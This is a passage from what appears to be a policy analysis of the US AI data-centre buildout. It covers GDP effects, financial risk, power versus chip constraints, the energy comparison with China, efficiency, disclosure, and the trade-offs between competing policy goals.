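Other figures look larger because they measure different things. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That share doesn't subtract imported equipment, and Furman doubted that the economy would have stood still without the boom. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been on earlier trends, but they also counted software and research spending.

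Furman's result could be too low. He warns in *What If?*, a set of simulations on his website, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and can understate effects. The result also leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, the main benefit supporters expect.

Some of the spending may also displace other industries. Construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22%. Furman points out that extra demand in an economy already at full employment pushes up interest rates. But his figures don't show how much of the fall in factory building had other causes, such as the completion of plants funded by earlier subsidies.

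The boom also brings financial risk. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, and predicts that developers will increasingly borrow in ways that hide the risk. In Furman's model, the end of the boom and the loss of AI stock gains would together cut growth by about half a percentage point in the following year. That would be painful but well short of a recession, unless trouble spread through the financial system, which the model represents poorly.

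### Whether power or chips limit growth

The argument for relaxing environmental rules is much stronger if electricity is the main constraint on American AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. But chips are scarce too, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

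Power and chips are both in short supply, but the power shortages are local while the chip shortage is worldwide. A developer that can't get power in Virginia can install its chips in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Faster American grid connections would therefore probably increase the US share of AI chips more than the total number worldwide. That share still matters to anyone who wants the chips under US control.

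China generated about 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2024, compared with about 4,400 TWh in the United States. Its electricity use grew by about 600 TWh that year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. China also added about 430 GW of generating capacity, while American developers added about 50 GW of large power plants. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt than plants that run all day, but the gap is still very large.

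That advantage can make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but not for a shortage of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large Huawei system needed a little over twice as much power per operation as an NVIDIA GB200 rack. Matching the reference campus with Huawei chips would therefore take about 2.3 GW, or some 16 TWh a year. China's electricity use grew by that much every ten days in 2024. Chip supply was a far greater obstacle, since the maximum output US officials thought Huawei could achieve in 2025 would have provided about 15% of the campus's computing power.

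Cheap electricity hardly changes the cost of AI either. At $60 per megawatt-hour, power for the reference campus costs about $420 million a year, less than 5% of the rental income from its chips. China benefits more from being able to connect new sites quickly, and this advantage will grow if it gets more chips. American policies on chips and power therefore affect each other. China has power ready for the chips it buys, so its ample electricity is a stronger argument for export controls than for keeping American coal plants open.

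China also supplies materials and parts for the American power system. The IEA warns that some data-centre electronics depend on inputs from a few producers, notably China. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. A flexible campus that replaces diesel engines with batteries would pollute less, but it might depend more on China, which the United States is trying to outpace.

### Where the goals agree

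A data centre can use efficiency gains to add computing capacity or to cut emissions. If a 1 GW campus improves its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, it can either run 17% more chips or keep the same number and save about 1 TWh a year, which avoids 0.4 million tonnes of emissions from gas. A developer short of power will usually add chips, so efficiency helps the industry but may do nothing for the climate unless a rule or price limits emissions.

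Flexible demand, in which data centres draw less grid power when supply is tight, can ease the conflict between industrial and environmental goals. It lets sites open sooner and reduces the need for new power plants, although diesel backup or extra coal power can cancel the environmental benefit. People who want to slow AI down have the most reason to object, because flexible data centres start computing years earlier.

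Better disclosure would help with all the goals if governments controlled who saw the details. A single confidential return could list a site's chips, peak demand, hourly electricity use, water and main users. Grid planners could then forecast demand, climate officials could check claims about clean power, and AI regulators could find large clusters. Iran's video shows that attackers are interested in exact locations, so the public version should give regional totals and each company's emissions, and leave out floor plans and security arrangements.

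### Which goal to put first

People who prioritise staying ahead of rival states in AI argue that the other goals depend on it, because a country that falls behind will have little influence over how others use the technology. This argument is persuasive if a short lead can produce a lasting military advantage, but it doesn't justify every project that adds electricity supply. For example, a gas plant that opens in 2031 won't help a country win the race if the race ends before then, as these people expect.

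People whose priority is preventing dangerous AI argue that a country can recover from losing some of its lead, but perhaps not from losing control of its own systems. They see a shortage of power or chips as giving them more time to prevent that. But an American delay doesn't bind China, and delay alone doesn't make models safer. A pause also forces a choice between safety and speed, because a developer can't train the next model as fast as possible during one.

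Others put protection of models and sites first, because a rival that steals a leading model's weights gets its capabilities without paying to develop them. On this view, a campus that can't resist theft should not train the most valuable models, however quickly it could open. The argument is weaker for a site that serves older models, because tight security there would delay useful work to protect less valuable models.

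Supporters of industry argue that growth pays for everything else, including research and cleaner power. The gains measured so far are too small to support that argument alone, so it depends mostly on future productivity. Amodei expects very fast growth but still thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices. He thinks much of the hostility to data centres comes from wider economic anxiety about AI, which cheaper electricity would not resolve.

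People who prioritise the environment point out that a gas plant chosen in a hurry can run for 30 years, and that neighbours breathe its pollution whether or not they use AI. Opponents can answer that data centres are expected to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. That is a fair argument against banning new campuses, but not for letting them emit for free. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from carbon dioxide at about $190 a tonne. If charged at that rate, a campus powered by onsite gas would owe $665 million a year, about 6% of what its chips could earn. The charge alone would not stop the emissions, but a developer could pay it and still gain from opening early.
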